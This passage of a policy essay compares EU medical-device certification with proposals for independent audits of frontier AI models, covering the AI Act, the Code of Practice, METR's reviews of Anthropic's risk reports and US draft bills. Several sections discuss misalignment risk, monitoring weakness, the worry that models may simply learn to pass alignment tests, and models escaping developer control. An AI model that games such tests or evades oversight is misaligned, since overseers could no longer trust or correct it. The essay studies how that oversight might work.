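Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A, which include medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, but the Commission has to take the requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those product laws. An AI system covered by Section B is still classed as "high-risk", but Article 43 does not apply to it, so neither do the powers over datasets and trained models.

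The Commission's device reform proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices from Section A to Section B. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move all the Section A laws there in its position on the Digital Omnibus, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026). The member states' governments refused, and under the deal of 7 May 2026 medical devices stayed in Section A and only machinery moved. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the dispute to continue mainly in the device reform, which MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, called the "critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns.

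Manufacturers object to complying with two laws for one product. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* argues that dual compliance would make regulation more complex and delay access to the market. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* maintains that Parliament's plan would not delete or weaken the high-risk requirements. The association wants them written into the device rules, which it says would remove overlaps while keeping standards high.

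The amended Act already deals with part of this complaint. One notified body checks both sets of requirements in one procedure, and the new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. The burden of interpreting two laws remains, and notified bodies still need two designations. Manufacturers have good reason to worry about the second designation, given the shortage of the past five years.

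The campaign group Health Action International argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would remain high-risk in name without meaningful high-risk obligations. It does not accept that copying the requirements into the device rules would close the gap. Much depends on how the copying is done. The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) insists that if the requirements leave the AI Act, they must become a full part of the MDR, including human oversight and the duties of hospitals and other users. It rejects the Commission's wording, under which future rules would have to take the requirements "into account", because this would also permit weaker requirements.

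MedTech Europe may be right that requirements can move from one law to another without loss, but, as the doctors point out, the Commission's text does not guarantee it. A binding list of the requirements, together with the assessors' powers over data and models, would answer most of the doctors' objection and still leave manufacturers with a single law to follow. Nobody could know how much of the AI Act would carry over until the Commission wrote the detailed rules.

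Certifiers side with the campaigners. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met in Dublin, TÜV-Verband warned against lowering the safety requirements for medical AI, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *TÜV-Verband warnt vor schwächeren KI-Vorgaben*. Its members would assess diagnostic software under either arrangement, so they have less money at stake than in the dispute over unannounced audits. Extra requirements would still give them more work to sell.

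The Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's text on 3 December 2026, so the move to Section B probably survived in some form. Reactions that day also suggest this. TÜV-Verband warned of new risks, including from exemptions from the AI Act. In *MDR-Reform*, Pharma Deutschland, a German pharmaceutical industry association, welcomed "important improvements" in how the device rules and the AI Act fit together.

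The reform still needs the agreement of the governments that refused the move in May. If they accept the move and it takes effect before August 2028, the AI Act's high-risk requirements will never have applied directly to a medical device.

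## The debate over notified bodies for frontier models, 2022 to 2026

No notified body certifies the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. Under the AI Act, their providers answer to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and may release a new model without outside approval. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several kinds of outside audit for frontier models, the most capable of these models. By autumn 2026, some of these proposals were circulating in the US Congress.

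### What EU law requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, though it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

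The AI Office can demand documents from a provider. After consulting a board of member state representatives, it may evaluate a model itself if the documents do not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Unlike a notified body, an expert appointed this way works for the regulator, but becomes involved only after the Commission has decided to evaluate a model.

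The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 provides for routine outside testing. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. Signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, with two exemptions. A company is exempt if its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a reference model that meets the code's conditions. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

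Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. No authority designates them, so the company judges whether they qualify. Because of the second exemption, a shortage of evaluators also leads to fewer outside assessments. When there were too few device certifiers after 2021, the EU extended the deadlines but kept the requirement.

### Four proposals for outside audits

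In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked at how audits work in finance, environmental protection and health. They found that the arrangements varied widely, and concluded that requiring audits would not by itself make AI developers accountable. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad result. The fake hip supports their conclusion that requiring audits is not enough, since every certifier the reporters approached was working within a legal audit system.

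*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Stein and colleagues, draws on nine regimes, including nuclear safety and the life sciences, to consider who should assess AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Their reasons are the size of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying developers' claims. Private firms under public oversight could handle security audits, governance audits and tests based only on a model's answers to questions.

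Homewood and colleagues propose a narrower kind of assessment in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The reviewer checks whether a company follows its safety framework, which is its own published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning such reviews. A reviewer can catch some lapses without any theory of AI risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. A reviewer who compared the number of chats with the filters' records might have noticed it sooner, much as an auditor at PIP could have compared gel purchases with output. But a compliance review does not assess whether the framework is good enough, which Homewood and colleagues treat separately as an adequacy review.

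*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious of the four proposals. Auditors with secure access to confidential information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. PIP's certifier would have needed something close to the highest level. Several contributors work at organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would probably gain work from the proposal.

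Medical regulation is one of several comparisons in this literature. Brundage and colleagues refer more to consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains.

### How well the device model fits

Very few companies build frontier models. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the nonprofit evaluator METR assessed AI agents used inside leading developers. An evaluator that falls out with one of four developers loses a large part of its work, whereas a notified body that refuses to certify a hip implant loses one client among many. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to see anything. But a regulator could easily monitor so small a market, and a company would struggle to change auditors unnoticed after a bad report.

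Qualified people are also scarce outside the AI laboratories. The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify some of METR's staff. The three-year wait that the device rules impose on recruits from industry would be long in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. AI would need fewer auditors in total, though, because they would cover a handful of companies rather than thousands of devices. Stein and colleagues still estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the EU might need hundreds of staff.

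The lack of a standard is a harder problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them, whereas a certifier can test a hip implant for wear with much more confidence.

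A company's own framework could serve as a temporary standard, but the company can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the latest version of Anthropic's framework dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science is this young, but it means that the standard can change while a reviewer is checking compliance with it. Evaluators have made more progress on the conditions they need for their own work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites AEF-1,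 a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025.

Speed is another problem, since device certification has taken more than a year on average. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6, its August report covered Claude Mythos 5, and by 1 September METR had published a summary of its evaluation of Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to that model and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Certifying each model would either delay releases or require hurried assessments. Auditors could instead examine the developer's safety procedures and monitor them continuously, as notified bodies do with a factory's quality system. They would still have to test new models, since a developer can follow sound procedures and still miss a new capability.

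Certification before sale also comes too late for some risks. Developers use their best models internally, to write code and run experiments, often before customers see them. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release, so a device-style certificate would never have covered it. The AI Act has a similar gap, because its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. These gaps are a reason to carry out outside assessment earlier rather than abandon it. In METR's pilot, four competing developers voluntarily let an outsider assess their internal use.

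### Remedies for conflicts of interest

The best evidence on changing how auditors are paid comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors, while others were randomly assigned an auditor. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report a polluting factory as compliant, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

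The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment or pooled fees would achieve alone. A second inspector can also repeat a pollution reading, whereas two competent evaluators may have good reasons to disagree about the same AI model. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence for combining random assignment with pooled payment. The AI Act's amended Article 75 adopts assignment for a few systems, but not pooled payment. A levy on all frontier developers would be simple to collect because there are so few of them, but it would have to be high enough to attract good auditors.

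A ban on consultancy would stop evaluators from judging safety measures they had helped to design. It could also affect who qualifies as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Anthropic's models to business customers. Under a strict rule against commercial ties, Accenture's position as both partner and evaluator would be difficult to defend, however careful its individual staff are.

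Rotation limits how familiar assessors become with a developer, but replacing one organisation with another works badly when only a few are competent, and each new one has to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Rotating individual assessors, as the device rules require, would be less disruptive. Public evaluators do not need to win clients, and they can handle secrets that a company would not give to a private firm. However, they have to compete with the laboratories' salaries, and a government that wants its national AI companies to succeed has its own conflict of interest.

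### METR's review of Anthropic

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It engaged METR to review that part of the report, and no regulator took part in the choice. METR is funded mainly by donations and did its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1 unpaid, so it had less to lose financially than a notified body would.

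Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

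Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, the public version of Anthropic's own report left out some of the evidence. The missing examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, which is a good argument for having someone read the private one.

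On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six-member team has company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis but kept the right to redact confidential information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list which important evidence it could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, agreed that catastrophic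 risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Deeper access thus meant that METR based its findings on more evidence that the public could not check. Notified bodies also keep most of their files confidential, but national authorities and joint assessment teams can read them. METR has no equivalent supervisor, and a critical review from it has no automatic consequences. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had no certificate to withhold, whereas a notified body would have to withhold one if it reached such a view of a device file.

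### Two plans for American law

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the laboratories' models, but they would not need a licence. A laboratory could pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours.

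To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also override some state laws, including those on third-party evaluation.

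Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Some notified bodies made much the same offer to the reporters with the fake hip, even though those bodies had been designated. Licensing therefore does not guarantee strict checks, but it lets a regulator remove a lenient auditor by withdrawing its licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, partly because the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others. One advantage of the draft is that registration would let evaluators start work quickly, whereas the device rules created a queue for designation.

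Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, and that some newer ideas were not ready to become legal text. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but was not reassured, because a company's opening draft tends to anchor what follows. Anthropic called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

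In November, Amodei (2026) published a plan that goes further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in the laboratories. Under this plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two of these ideas address weaknesses of the device model. Embedded evaluators can observe internal use, and the waiting period would give them time to assess a model before the developer relied on it.

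Amodei calls the plan an early outline, and a law would still have to specify who selects, pays and can dismiss the evaluators. Gyges objects to the voluntary arrangement mainly because Anthropic can end METR's authority at any time. A statutory right of access would remove that problem, but a developer that could still choose its evaluator could pick a more accommodating one next time.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge deserves an answer, because Anthropic could probably afford the new requirements more easily than a small competitor could. Limiting the rules to the largest developers would address much of the concern.

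A bill proposed in the Massachusetts Senate would require large AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. That schedule is much closer to the pace of new models than the five-year term of a device certificate. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.
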